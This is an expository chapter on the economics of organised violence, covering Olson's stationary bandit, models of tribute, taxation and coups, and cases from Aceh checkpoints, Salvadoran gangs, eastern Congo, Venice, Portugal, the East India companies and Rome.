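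A peace agreement made it possible to test this. After thirty years of civil war, the Indonesian government withdrew more than 30,000 soldiers and police from Aceh between September 2005 and January 2006. On the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the number of checkpoints inside Aceh fell from about 30 to two or three during the study. The last part of the road runs through North Sumatra, a province unaffected by the withdrawal, and the dozen or so checkpoints there stayed open.

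When the number of checkpoints on the whole route fell by 10 per cent, officers in North Sumatra raised their average bribe by roughly 5 to 8 per cent. These figures imply that a driver's total bill fell, as one would expect if each officer set his own price. However, when Olken and Barron used a second road for comparison and included weigh stations, they estimated, less precisely, that the average bribe rose by about 10 per cent. That would leave the total bill unchanged, as if a single commander were setting the charges. The remaining officers almost certainly took advantage of the others' departure, but it is less clear how much the drivers saved.

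Combining protectors therefore has opposite effects on what customers pay in the two cases. Putting the four independent checkpoints under one commander would cut the truck's bill from 80 to 50, because each checkpoint's charge had been driving away the others' customers. The Salvadoran gangs had been fighting over which of them could charge a truck, rather than each charging it for the same delivery, and peace let them charge more.

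### Why a truce can cost customers more

Brown and colleagues explain their result with a model of two gangs in one town. Each gang decides how hard to fight and how much to charge the distributor for each unit the distributor sells there. Fighting is harder for a gang that is also collecting large sums, because it has only so many members and war makes collecting more dangerous. A gang at war therefore charges less than it would in peacetime.

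The table puts simple numbers into their equations. Shoppers would take 2,000 units if the goods were free and none at $2, and the distributor has no other costs.

| | War | Truce |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs' charge per unit | $0.83 | $1.00 |
| Units sold | 586 | 500 |
| Value of the goods to shoppers | $1,000 | $875 |
| Cost of fighting | $142 | $0 |
| Gangs' profit | $343 | $500 |
| Gain to distributor and shoppers | $515 | $375 |

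The truce saves the 142 dollars the gangs were spending on fighting. It also raises their charge by about a fifth, so the distributor raises its price, shoppers buy less, and 125 dollars' worth of trade disappears. Together, the gangs, the distributor and its shoppers end up with slightly more than before, 875 dollars instead of 858. But the gangs gain 157 dollars, while the distributor and its shoppers lose 140. A shopkeeper who knew only what he paid would see his own loss of money but not the overall gain.

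The overall gain is small, and it would become a loss if the gangs spent so little on fighting that the lost trade outweighed the saving. The table also leaves out the people the gangs kill, and stopping those killings is the main reason for wanting a truce. The Salvadoran central bank estimated the direct and indirect costs of the gangs at up to 16 per cent of national income, which includes far more than the money drivers handed over.

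Low charges are therefore weak evidence that competition between armed protectors is working well, since the protectors may be too busy fighting to collect. A rise in charges after a truce is a poor reason to prefer war, although Brown and colleagues warn that the extra money may entrench the gangs.

Even then, the Salvadoran gangs did not take everything they could. They sometimes seized a truck's whole cargo or attacked its driver when people refused to pay, but they generally preferred a steady income to measures that would keep the trucks from coming back.

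## When does a monopolist of force hold back?

A gang that seized every truck's cargo would soon have no trucks left to stop, so it has a reason to take less. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, based a theory of government on this kind of restraint. He got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, one of the warlords who controlled much of China in the 1920s. Feng taxed his territory heavily and kept much of the money. But he also used his army to suppress bandits, including White Wolf's large roving force, and most of his subjects apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson was puzzled that people would prefer a thief who stayed to one who soon left.

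Olson argued that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit will take it. People who expect to lose everything produce very little, so even the bandits stay poor. A stationary bandit, Olson's term for one who can hold a territory and keep the others out, will be collecting from the same people next year. He does better by taking a regular share of what they produce and letting them keep the rest, so that they have a reason to plant and save. He also gains by forbidding anyone to kill or maim his taxpayers, and by paying for anything that raises their output enough to bring him more in taxes than it costs. Olson compared him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thought the usual comparison with a wolf was misleading.

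Olson believed that most governments of large populations began this way. A band of 50 or 100 hunters can keep the peace by agreement. In a society of a million, the problem that weakens a village watch is far worse, because anyone who helps to establish order gets only about a millionth of the gain. Olson wrote that nobody had ever found a large society that set up a peaceful order by agreement among its members. *Organizing Violence* (Bates, Greif and Singh, 2002) mentions an intermediate case in which warring clans in medieval Genoa jointly hired a specialist in violence to stop them from fighting each other. This is compatible with Olson's view if there were few enough clans for each to notice the benefit.

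A stationary bandit's restraint has limits. Olson had read about a villager in southern Italy who favoured monarchy because a king owns his country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it is wrong. Olson agreed that a king has reason to maintain what he owns, but compared him to someone who owns every house in the country and everyone's labour, and can charge a monopoly price for all of it.

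### How much to take and how much to spend

McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, turned this argument into a mathematical model. A ruler chooses a tax rate, t, and an amount, G, to spend on public goods such as order and roads. Y(G) is what his subjects could produce with that spending if he did not tax them. People work and invest less when they keep less of what they make, so they actually produce only a share of this, r(t). The ruler collects t·r(t)·Y(G) in taxes and tries to make what he has left after his spending as large as possible:

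t·r(t)·Y(G) − G

The ruler raises the tax rate until the fall in output from a further increase would cancel out the gain from the higher rate. This happens when r(t) + t·r′(t) = 0, where r′(t) is the rate at which r changes as t rises, and is negative. G does not appear in this condition, so the ruler's best tax rate is the same however much he spends.

The ruler increases his spending until the last pound brings in one more pound in taxes, which means t·r(t)·Y′(G) = 1. Dividing both sides by t gives r(t)·Y′(G) = 1/t. For example, at a tax rate of one third, he stops when the last pound of spending adds three pounds to his subjects' output. Another pound would still add almost three pounds to their output, but he would get back slightly less than he spent.

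Olson called a ruler's stake in total output an encompassing interest. The larger the share of extra output the ruler collects, the more he will spend to increase output.

Suppose that r(t) = 1 − t and Y(G) = 8√G. The ruler's revenue is then t(1 − t)·8√G. The product t(1 − t) reaches its maximum of one quarter when t is one half, so he collects 2√G and has 2√G − G left after spending G. The amount left is highest when G is 1. His subjects could then produce 8, but the tax reduces their output to 4. He collects 2 and spends 1, which leaves him 1, and his subjects keep 2.

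In this example, nobody would produce anything without public spending, so the subjects are much better off than in anarchy, though still much worse off than they could be. If the ruler kept the same tax rate but spent all the revenue on public goods, G would be 4, output would be 8, and the subjects would keep 4. They would do best with a tax rate of one quarter and all the revenue spent on public goods. They would then produce 9 and keep 6.75.

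McGuire and Olson proved that a majority in a democracy will transfer less to itself than an autocrat would, even if the majority is just as selfish. Its members earn money in the market, so a tax that reduces output also reduces their earnings. If they earn a large enough share of the country's income (one third in McGuire and Olson's example), they will transfer nothing to themselves and will provide the ideal amount of public goods.

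| Who sets the tax | Tax rate | Public spending | Output | Income left after tax | Kept by those in power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler with no other income | 50% | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Group earning a fifth of market income | 37.5% | 1.56 | 6.25 | 3.91 | 0.78 |
| Group earning a third or more | 25% | 2.25 | 9 | 6.75 | 0 |

These results assume that the people in power pay the same tax rate as everyone else. A group that could exempt itself would have much less reason to hold back. Olson also warned that many democracies are not run by broad majorities. A lobby whose members earn 1 per cent of national income has reason to keep seeking favours until the loss to society is a hundred times the lobby's gain.

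The autocrat in the model refrains from taking everything only because people work less when he taxes them more, and that reason would weaken if machines did their work. Olson thought that real autocrats had often taxed as heavily as the model predicts. He wrote that the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain collected all they could, and that the Roman Empire eventually taxed at or above the revenue-maximising rate. But he didn't estimate that rate for any of them, and without an estimate it is hard to tell whether a ruler took the most he could get or somewhat less.

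### A ruler who expects to be gone next year

A ruler benefits from his subjects' future output only if he is still in power to tax it. Suppose a mill worth 100 earns its owner 20 a year, and the ruler takes half. If he expects to rule for twenty years, he will collect 200 from the mill by leaving it alone. If he expects to rule for only one more year, he can collect 10 in tax or seize the mill and get 100. Olson argued that an autocrat gains by seizing any asset that will bring him less in taxes over the rest of his rule than it is worth today. A ruler who expects to lose power soon also gains by refusing to repay his debts, and by printing money that will cause inflation later. If he does not care about the future at all, he behaves like a roving bandit even though he stays in one place.

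The same is true of public spending that takes time to pay off. In the example above, suppose that this year's spending determines next year's harvest, and that the subjects have just harvested 4. A ruler who intends to stay takes 2, spends 1 and keeps 1, and can do the same every year. A ruler who is about to lose power takes all 4 and spends nothing, so his successor has no harvest to tax the next year.

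Most rulers are somewhere in between, since they do not know how long they will last. If this ruler has a three in four chance of surviving each year, he can expect to clear 4 in total by holding back, the same as he would get by taking the whole harvest now. He gains more by holding back only if his chance of survival is higher than that.

A plot against a ruler can therefore harm his subjects even if it fails, because it makes him less sure of his future. Olson thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". Doubt about borders has a similar effect. A warlord who expects to keep his army but may lose a particular valley has little reason to build anything there.

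Succession makes the problem worse. An autocrat cannot let anyone else have the power to install the next ruler, because whoever had it could also use it to remove him. When he dies, there may be nobody with the authority to choose his successor. Olson suggested that this was one reason so many societies accepted hereditary kings, although a king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job. An obvious heir reduces the risk of a war over the throne, and a king who cares about his heir has a reason to consider what happens after his own death.

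Olson concluded that fast growth under dictatorship lasts for only one or two dictators. China has since become a large exception, growing rapidly under Deng Xiaoping and several of his successors. It contradicts Olson's prediction more clearly than his point about succession, because its leaders handed over power peacefully for much of that time.

### Too little tribute and too much

Olson's ruler holds back because he wants next year's taxes. Bates and colleagues examined how large those taxes must be to restrain him. Their model has two groups of producers, who can work, arm themselves or rest, and a specialist in violence, who produces nothing. Without the specialist, the groups can prevent raids by spending effort on weapons or by working so little that they have nothing worth stealing. He can make both measures unnecessary by punishing raiders, provided he does not rob the groups himself.

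Each year, the groups decide whether to pay the specialist a tax and whether to raid each other. He then decides whether to seize the property of one of them. The groups pay as long as neither has raided and he has never seized anything. If he seizes property, they stop paying for good and arm themselves. He can then live by robbery as a warlord, but his victims will be poorer and harder to rob.

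Suppose each group grows a crop worth 100. Trying to seize a crop costs the specialist 10 and succeeds half the time. He would make 10 a year as a warlord. Each year he has an even chance of surviving to the next, so all his future years together are worth as much to him as one year's income now. He has costs only when he attacks someone, so everything the groups pay him is tribute.

| Tax rate | Yearly tribute | Gain from robbing a group that has paid | Gain from punishing a group that has not paid | Future loss from either | What happens |
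|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 35 | 40 | 10 | He robs a group that has paid |
| 22% | 44 | 29 | 40 | 34 | He leaves payers alone and would punish a refuser |
| 30% | 60 | 25 | 40 | 50 | He would not punish a refuser, so nobody has to pay |

At 10 per cent, the tribute is too small to be worth protecting. The monopolist collects 20, and each group keeps 90. Trying to seize one group's crop brings him 45 on average and costs 10, for a gain of 35. He then loses 20 a year in tribute but makes 10 a year as a warlord, so his future is worth only 10 less than before.

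At a tax rate of 30 per cent, the monopolist has too much to lose for his threats to be credible. If one group refuses to pay, he could gain 40 on average by attacking it, but the attack would end the tribute and cost him 50. The groups know this, so they can safely refuse. With these numbers, the arrangement works only at tax rates between 20 and 25 per cent.

More generally, let F be each group's crop, τ the tax rate, q the chance that a seizure succeeds, C the cost of attempting it, T the yearly tribute, W a warlord's yearly income, and δ the value today of a pound next year. The specialist leaves payers alone and punishes refusers if

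q(1 − τ)F − C ≤ (T − W)·δ/(1 − δ) ≤ qF − C

The middle term is what the monopolist loses in the future by using force. It has to be large enough to stop him from robbing people who pay, but small enough that he will still punish people who don't.

The upper limit depends on the model's assumption that the groups react to the punishment of a tax evader exactly as they would to a robbery. Many real subjects would not react this way. If subjects could tell the two apart and kept paying after a justified punishment, a rich ruler could enforce his taxes without risking his income. But he still could not charge whatever he liked, because at some point his subjects would prefer to arm themselves.

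The lower limit is more robust, and it rises when the specialist's position is less secure. If his chance of surviving each year falls from one half to one third, the groups have to pay at least 30 per cent to keep him from robbing them. Growing wealth can also give him a reason to rob them. If the crops double in value but the groups still pay a total of 40, he gains 80 by robbing one of them and loses only 30 later.

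Bates and colleagues use Liberia to illustrate what happens when tribute falls. Liberia's government got most of its revenue from trade, and a worldwide recession in the late twentieth century reduced the price and quantity of the country's iron, rubber and timber exports. The United States also cut its support after Liberia stopped allowing it to station forces there. The government printed money to pay its bills, which reduced the value of soldiers' wages. Soldiers began to harass civilians, and officers forced foreign firms to take them on as partners. Businesses then hired their own protection, and political order collapsed. This sequence fits the model well, although a recession that severe could have caused a political crisis in other ways.

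Medieval England is one example of excessive demands. Wealthy landowners had been willing to help pay for the king's courts, which protected their property better than private armies did. But they rebelled when Richard I and his brother John demanded much more money, largely for crusades and wars in France.

### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Historical cases like these show that a theory is plausible, but authors can choose cases that fit it. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) tested when bandits settle down by following 239 villages and their 411 mining sites in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. The central government had lost control of much of the region, and militias, foreign-backed groups and units of the Congolese army ran protection rackets there.

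Some of these groups closely resembled governments. In 2017, one called the NDC-R had 2,377 fighters and administrators and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It had its own anthem, counted each village's population, collected a monthly tax from every adult, and punished theft and tax evasion. It also took 10 per cent of businesses' turnover, a rate it chose to compete with the Congolese state's.

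No official records showed who had controlled each village, so surveyors reconstructed the history from people's memories. They spent a week in each village, trained residents as local historians, interviewed six to eight households, and checked the accounts against one another. The resulting yearly record covers 1995 to 2013 and shows who controlled each village, what they taxed, and whether they protected anyone.

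The test compares two minerals that differ in how easily armed groups can tax them. Coltan, an ore used in electronics, is bulky. A miner can dig about 20 kilograms a day, and porters carry it out in sacks, so an armed group with a roadblock can easily tax it. A gold miner finds at most about ten grams a day and can hide it. If armed groups settle where they can collect taxes, a higher coltan price should draw them to the mines, but a higher gold price should not.

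Coltan and gold prices both rose sharply for reasons unrelated to Congolese villages. In 2000, Sony announced the PlayStation 2, which used coltan, and buyers rushed to secure supplies. The price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for a safe place for their money. For each mineral, Sánchez de la Sierra compared how places with and without it changed as its US price changed. The table converts his estimates into the percentage-point effect of a doubling in price.

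| | Coltan price doubles | Gold price doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group controls the mine | +5 | No clear change |
| Armed group protects the mine | +4 | No clear change |
| Armed group taxes output leaving the mine | +4 | No clear change |
| Armed group charges miners to enter | No clear change | +3 (weak evidence) |
| Armed group controls the village | No clear change | +8 |
| Armed group protects the village | No clear change | +10 |

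Armed groups took over coltan mines when coltan became more valuable, but when gold became more valuable, they moved into the villages where miners' families lived and spent the money. The coltan effect was concentrated in mines near airstrips, from which traders flew the ore out. The groups also adapted their administrations to what they could tax. They became more likely to tax the food market and set up a tax office in gold villages, and less likely to run a tax office or a court in coltan villages.

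These effects are modest, and they rest on people's memories of events ten or more years earlier, which are bound to contain mistakes. But it is hard to see why those mistakes would produce such different patterns for the two minerals. Fighting in Congo might also have affected the price of coltan, because the country produced up to a fifth of the world's supply. However, the coltan results hold when Sánchez de la Sierra looks only at 1999 to 2001, when the cause of the price rise is well known.

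Violence continued after armed groups settled down, because the mines they could tax were also worth fighting over. The share of coltan districts that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold districts.

### Were the villagers better off?

Olson's theory implies that people should gain when a bandit settles among them. To test this, Sánchez de la Sierra built a welfare index from cattle purchases, weddings (which are expensive) and migration into the village. Villages scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when a militia controlled them than when nobody did, and about a third of a standard deviation higher under Congolese army units. Villages under outside groups, most of them linked to foreign ethnic groups, scored no higher than villages without an armed ruler.

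Armed groups may have picked villages that were going to prosper anyway. Sánchez de la Sierra therefore also used a 2003 peace agreement, after which regional militias and the largest outside group withdrew from most of their territory. This method gives a much larger estimate of the benefit from militia rule, about 0.7 of a standard deviation, and still shows no clear benefit from outside groups. Nearly all of the militia benefit comes from migration, and there is no detectable effect on cattle. People evidently moved to villages that militias held, much as Feng's subjects preferred him to White Wolf, but that doesn't mean they grew richer there. The other villages also caught up after 2003, perhaps because the war had ended.

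The result for outside groups fits Olson's argument poorly. They ran a tax administration in 68 per cent of the years in which they controlled a village, the same share as regional militias, so they seem to have had a similar stake in its output. Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that the militias cared more about the population. But the benefit came mainly from regional militias, and where villagers were asked, they considered these militias legitimate in only 20 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent for outside groups. The study gives clearer evidence about where bandits settle than about why some of them rule better.

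A later event in the same region tests the time horizon more directly. By 2009, armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting a number of remote villages. A military operation then stopped them from collecting taxes there. Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues, in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, found that the rebels responded by plundering the people they had previously taxed. An earlier version of the study, *On the Ends of the State* by Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues, emphasises that the same bandits did both the taxing and the plundering. The operation had left them with no future income to protect. They had also just come under attack, so some of the violence may have been motivated by revenge or an urgent need for money.

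Where the state negotiated with rebels instead, the rebels did not turn to plunder. But Henn and colleagues found that negotiating damaged the state's legitimacy and encouraged new rebel groups to form, presumably because others saw that rebellion could lead to a deal.

### Rulers who want something else

Stationary bandits hold back only if they want revenue more than whatever they could get by ruining their subjects. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Cowen objected that Olson treats the bandit as something like a profit-maximising firm, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both firmly controlled their countries, and their policies caused famines that killed millions of their subjects.

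Olson believed that his theory covered communist rulers. An autocrat can spend any amount on armies, prestige and conquest, so he wants as much revenue as he can get. Olson thought that Stalin's system captured a larger share of output for its own purposes than any other kind of regime had. This explains why Stalin took so much, but not why a ruler with many years of rule ahead of him would let so many taxpayers starve, unless he valued something else more highly or badly misjudged the effects of his policies.

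A different objection, from Konrad and Skaperdas, is that McGuire and Olson's model counts the production that taxes discourage but not the effort that people put into resisting and collecting them. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, rival rulers can leave a country producing less than it did in anarchy, because they fight over what they collect. Which model fits better depends on how people respond to a tax collector. A gold miner who gives up mining lowers output in the way McGuire and Olson describe, while one who spends his evenings hiding gold acts more like the peasants in Konrad and Skaperdas's model.

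### Promises that nobody can enforce

McGuire and Olson's ruler sets a tax rate of one half and sticks to it, but he could demand more later, like the lord who attracts settlers with a low charge. Olson recognized that an autocrat gains if people trust him not to confiscate their property, so he has every reason to promise that he won't. But no judge can enforce the promise, because an autocrat is by definition a ruler whom no judge can overrule.

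In the model of Bates and colleagues, the subjects' threat to stop paying and take up arms takes the place of the judge. The threat works only if the subjects can act together and still have weapons, or can get them quickly. Olson doubted that large populations could act together in this way, for the same reason he doubted they could set up a government by agreement. He also noted that determined autocrats have stayed in power while inflicting terrible suffering.

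Subjects are better able to restrain a ruler when a few of them have power of their own. According to Bates and colleagues, the Magna Carta settlement gave the rebel barons four castles in important locations as a pledge that the king would keep his word. Olson gave the example of England after 1689, where decades of civil conflict had left no faction strong enough to dominate the others. Its leaders agreed to a Parliament that included them all, along with independent judges and a Bill of Rights, and people gradually came to trust the government to respect their property. By then, the king was no longer a monopolist of force in Olson's sense. He could not overrule the judges, and if he had tried, he could not have defeated everyone who objected.

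## Who keeps the surplus from protection?

After 1689, England's king could not raise taxes without Parliament, so he had to share the benefits of controlling force with the people who paid for it. Lane expected the division of the surplus from protection to depend on who owned the violence-controlling enterprise. Citizens who owned it would keep its costs and tribute low, leaving the merchants among them with the largest protection rents. A monarch would collect as much tribute as he could and would not care whether his merchants did better than foreign ones. If the soldiers or officials who ran the enterprise also owned it, as in a military junta, they would raise their own pay and still charge their subjects a high price for protection.

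Tilly added a fourth owner, a dominant class such as landlords or merchants. A government controlled by this class would pass the tribute on to its members and choose wars and trade rules to suit their businesses. If the government escaped that control, it would spend more on its own staff and grow larger.

Tilly's prince collects 75 million pounds a year for protection that costs him 50 million and is worth 100 million to his subjects. The table uses these figures to show how each kind of owner might divide the surplus, in millions of pounds.

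| Owner | Pay above the necessary cost | Tribute | Owner's gain | Gain to everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All citizens | 0 | 0 | 50 | Nobody else pays |
| A monarch | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Soldiers and officials | 15 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| A dominant class | 0 | 25 | 55 | −5 |

In this example, the dominant class would lose 40 million without protection. It pays 10 million in taxes and gets the whole tribute back as salaries for easy jobs and interest on loans to the government. Everyone else pays 65 million for protection worth 60 million to them.

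Taxpayers do equally well under the monarch and under the soldiers. The two cases differ only in the accounts, because soldiers take most of their gain as wages, which look like a cost. To find this gain, a historian would have to compare soldiers' pay with what similar men earned in civilian work. To detect a dominant class, the historian would need to know who paid the taxes, who lent to the government and whose ships the navy escorted.

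Lane probably makes his monarch too indifferent to merchants, since a king who taxes their profits gains when they prosper. Also, few violence-controlling enterprises have had a single owner. In the notes to *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, Lane mentioned tax farmers, who collected taxes as a private business, and officeholders who ran their offices as enterprises to get as much income from them as possible.

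### The merchants of Venice and the king of Portugal

Venice fits Lane's description of a citizen-owned enterprise only if "citizens" means its nobles. Around 1500, about 2,500 men sat on the Great Council, in a city of over 100,000 people. The state built large merchant galleys and auctioned the right to operate them on particular voyages. The winning bidder had to carry other Venetians' cargo at freight rates regulated by the Senate, many of whose members were merchants. A Venetian with a few sacks of pepper could therefore send them home on a well-armed ship without paying whatever the operator asked.

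A speech attributed to Doge Tommaso Mocenigo in 1423 put the merchants' profits at about 4 million ducats a year. The state's revenue at the time, including revenue from its mainland and overseas possessions, was roughly 1.6 million ducats. Historians distrust the speech. The profits also include an ordinary return on the merchants' capital, so they do not measure protection rent. But the figures suggest that Venetian merchants earned more from trade than the state collected in revenue.

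These profits also helped keep merchants honest. Investors could not watch a merchant who was away with their money for nine months. But a merchant who cheated them could lose access to the protected trade, which was worth more to him over a career than one stolen cargo.

Taxpayers who did not trade benefited less. From 1262, Venice paid 5 per cent interest on the loans it forced wealthier residents to make, and it funded much of that interest by taxing everyday goods such as salt and wine. The lenders look more like Tilly's dominant class than Lane's citizens.

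By the historian Vitorino Magalhães Godinho's figures, the Portuguese king's own trade in Asian spices brought in nearly two-fifths of the crown's revenue in 1518–19. Portuguese officials in the Indian Ocean also made Asian ships carry a pass called a *cartaz*, which was cheap but usually obliged a ship to call at a Portuguese fort and pay customs duties there. The Portuguese navy was the main danger to a ship without a pass, so Tilly would have called this a racket.

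The king of Portugal owned the enterprise, but its managers kept some of the proceeds. He usually appointed the captains of his forts for three years, and many of them traded on their own account and extorted extra payments from merchants. A letter from Lisbon to Goa and its reply took more than a year, so the king often learned what a captain had taken only after the captain had spent it.

### Putting the warships inside the firm

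The Danish historian Niels Steensgaard argued in *The Asian Trade Revolution of the Seventeenth Century* (1974) that the Dutch and English East India companies succeeded because they provided their own protection. A merchant on the overland caravan routes might pay tolls of 10 in three years out of four and 40 in the fourth, an average of 17.5. A company that spent 12 every year on its own guns and forts would save an average of 5.5 a year and know its costs when it agreed to sell pepper in advance. The company kept the tribute that a ruler along the route would have charged.

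Phillips and Sharman (2020) call such firms "company-states", hybrids that played a leading part in the first centuries of European expansion. The companies' charters gave them a monopoly on their country's trade with Asia and the right to wage war and make treaties there.

In *Evolution of Empire* (1991), Sanjay Subrahmanyam and Luís Filipe Thomaz accused Steensgaard of inferring that the companies were better organised from the fact that they won. They also objected that he built his picture of a corrupt Portuguese "customs-house operation" from documents scattered across the whole sixteenth century, as if nothing had changed. A fairer test would compare what each side spent on protection for each ton of pepper it shipped. Without that comparison, we cannot rule out that the companies won because they had more capital or arrived when Portugal was weak.

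The Dutch company sometimes ruined the people it had promised to protect. Between 1602 and 1609 it made agreements with leading men of the Banda Islands, then the world's only source of nutmeg. They promised to sell it all their spices, and it promised to defend them against the Portuguese and other enemies. Many islanders kept selling to others. In 1621 Jan Pieterszoon Coen, who had told his directors that they could not "carry on trade without war nor war without trade", conquered the islands. About 1,000 of perhaps 15,000 inhabitants remained. The company then used enslaved workers to grow the nutmeg. This was plunder by Lane's definition, since the victims could no longer keep producing.

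In 1765 the English company acquired the right to collect taxes in Bengal. Robert Clive, the company's governor there, expected a yearly surplus of about £1.65 million. A parliamentary committee later counted more than £2 million in presents that the company's employees had received in Bengal after 1757. Shareholders raised their dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766, and in 1767 the British government demanded £400,000 a year. By 1772, after a terrible famine in Bengal and heavy military spending, the company needed a government loan. No ruler in Bengal could charge it tribute any longer, but its employees, its shareholders and the British state had all claimed the same surplus.

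### Lane's four stages

Lane thought the largest gains had passed over time from people with weapons to their customers, and then to inventors and manufacturers. He divided the history of capitalism into four stages. The first was anarchy and plunder. In the second, tribute takers attracted customers and fought to establish exclusive territories. In the third, merchants and landlords earned more from protection rents than rulers did from tribute. In the fourth, new technology became a larger source of profit than cheap protection. A cotton manufacturer with better machines could undersell his rivals even if they all paid the same for protection.

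Tilly suggested that England was entering the third stage by 1698, when the writer Charles Davenant complained that government borrowing at high interest rates was restricting trade. His complaint is awkward evidence because it shows that lenders were doing well while many merchants were not. The stages also overlapped. The English company relied on tribute in Bengal in the same decade that James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in Lancashire. Lane's sequence works better as a description of where the largest fortunes came from in parts of western Europe than as a path that every society follows.

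### What it costs to keep guards loyal

An owner who cannot do all his own fighting needs guards, but guards strong enough to collect his tribute may also be able to keep it for themselves. Besley and Robinson (2010), in *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* ("Who guards the guards?"), modelled a government that needs an effective army but knows that the army might stage a coup.

A hypothetical government has 1,000 soldiers, who could each earn 10 a year in civilian work. If they seize power next year, they will share 40,000, or 40 each. They have an even chance of success and get nothing if they fail, so a coup is worth 20 to each soldier on average. The government must therefore promise each soldier at least 20 next year, twice what he could earn elsewhere. Economists call a wage set above the market rate to encourage good behaviour an efficiency wage.

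The government could also keep only 500 soldiers. Each would get 80 from a successful coup, because fewer men would share the prize. But if such a small army would succeed only one time in eight, a coup would again be worth 10 on average to each man, and the ordinary wage would be enough. The country would then have only half the protection.

*Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie, 2014) summarises Besley and Robinson's result that the ruler pays the efficiency wage if he can commit to it in advance, and keeps the army small if he can't. The soldiers in the example will not be loyal for a promise of 20 next year if they expect to get 10.

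Roman emperors faced this problem with the Praetorian Guard. When the guards made Claudius emperor in AD 41, he promised each of them 15,000 sesterces, about five years' pay. Marcus Aurelius and his co-emperor promised 20,000 in 161. In 193, after guardsmen had murdered the emperor Pertinax, two men bid for the throne at their camp. Didius Julianus won with an offer of 25,000 and ruled for 66 days. By 193 coins contained much less silver, so the real price had risen far less than the nominal price.

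His successor, Septimius Severus, dismissed the Praetorians, replaced them with men from his own legions and raised the whole army's pay. According to the historian Cassius Dio, he advised his sons to "enrich the soldiers, and scorn all other men". His son Caracalla raised pay again. The next emperor, Macrinus, complained that this rise cost 280 million sesterces a year and tried to save money by offering new recruits the old, lower rates. He did not change serving soldiers' terms, but Dio writes that they suspected he would do so later. In 218 many of them joined a rebellion in favour of a boy of about fourteen, whose family had also promised them money.

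Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, describe the same difficulty for a wealthy elite that wants to avoid democracy because voters would tax it to pay for public goods. The elite can allow democracy, build an army to repress the citizens and pay the soldiers enough to keep them loyal, or build the army but pay it less and risk a coup. It prefers to allow democracy when inequality is low, since voters would then redistribute less, or when repression is likely to fail.

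A democracy that inherits a large army is in an even weaker position. The soldiers know that voters will cut the army when they can, so they discount promises of future pay. The government can offer more money now, but this may not make up for what the soldiers expect to lose later. In this model, a foreign enemy can make democracy safer. Voters who need the army for defence have their own reason to keep paying it, so the soldiers can believe their promises.

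Acemoglu and his co-authors use Central America as an example. Elites in Guatemala and El Salvador built armies to repress the poor, and by the 1950s the armies had become strong enough to set up dictatorships of their own. Costa Rica disbanded its army in 1949 and has remained a democracy. These cases fit the theory, but Costa Rica had a more peaceful history even before 1949, with only one coup since 1891, so the lack of an army may not be the main reason it stayed democratic.

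Guards can also betray a ruler by standing aside. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because these armies often survive a change of regime intact and so have little reason to save the ruler. During Egypt's 2011 uprising, for example, the army chose not to use force against the protesters, and President Hosni Mubarak lost power.

In Amegashie's model, a weak army has more bargaining power than a strong one. An army will fight for the ruler if what it would lose from his fall, multiplied by how much it reduces the risk of that fall, at least equals the cost of fighting. Suppose fighting costs 10 and the ruler has an 80 per cent chance of falling if the army stands aside. A strong army that can cut this to 30 per cent will fight if it would lose at least 20 when he falls. A weak army that can cut it only to 60 per cent will not fight unless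 it would lose at least 50, so the ruler has to pay it more. This result holds only if citizens are ready to rebel. If the army itself is the main danger to the ruler, a stronger army gets more.

### How taxpayers won a share

Rulers needed the cooperation of civilians as well as soldiers. Tilly argued that European kings fought to defeat their rivals, and that war forced them to get money, food and recruits from reluctant subjects. When people resisted hard enough, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative assemblies. In this account, kings made concessions because collecting by force alone was too expensive, not because they set out to create accountable government.

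Lenders had a strong position in this bargain because a king at war needed money at once. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 per cent. By 1715 the French crown owed about 3 billion francs, or some eighteen years of revenue. Britain, where Parliament controlled taxation, collected more from its people. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income, almost three times the French level. This fits the idea that people will pay more tax when they have a say in how the government spends it. But Britain also relied heavily on customs and excise duties, which cost less to collect than taxes on land.

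The political scientist Robert Bates and the economist Da-Hsiang Donald Lien developed the bargaining argument in a 1985 paper, *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government*. A ruler has to offer more to people who can move or hide their wealth. A merchant who can send his money to Amsterdam can ask for a say in policy, while a peasant with a field has much less bargaining power. This extends Lane's point about runaway taxpayers and helps explain why the early concessions went mostly to people with property. Tilly noted that the property rights European states came to protect were mainly those of capital.

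Tilly admitted that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". In *Kings as Judges* (2021), Deborah Boucoyannis argues that the bargaining story misreads England, its best-known example. She says Parliament took root because medieval English kings were strong enough to make great lords attend and pay taxes, while weaker kings elsewhere could not. If so, an assembly may reflect a ruler's strength as much as his need for revenue.

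War has also failed to produce such bargains in many places. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), Miguel Angel Centeno found that Latin American governments paid for much of their nineteenth-century warfare with foreign loans and customs duties, so they had little need to build strong tax systems or negotiate with ordinary taxpayers. Tilly similarly argued that in the twentieth century, client states of the United States and the Soviet Union could get weapons from abroad and avoid much of the bargaining that earlier European rulers had needed.

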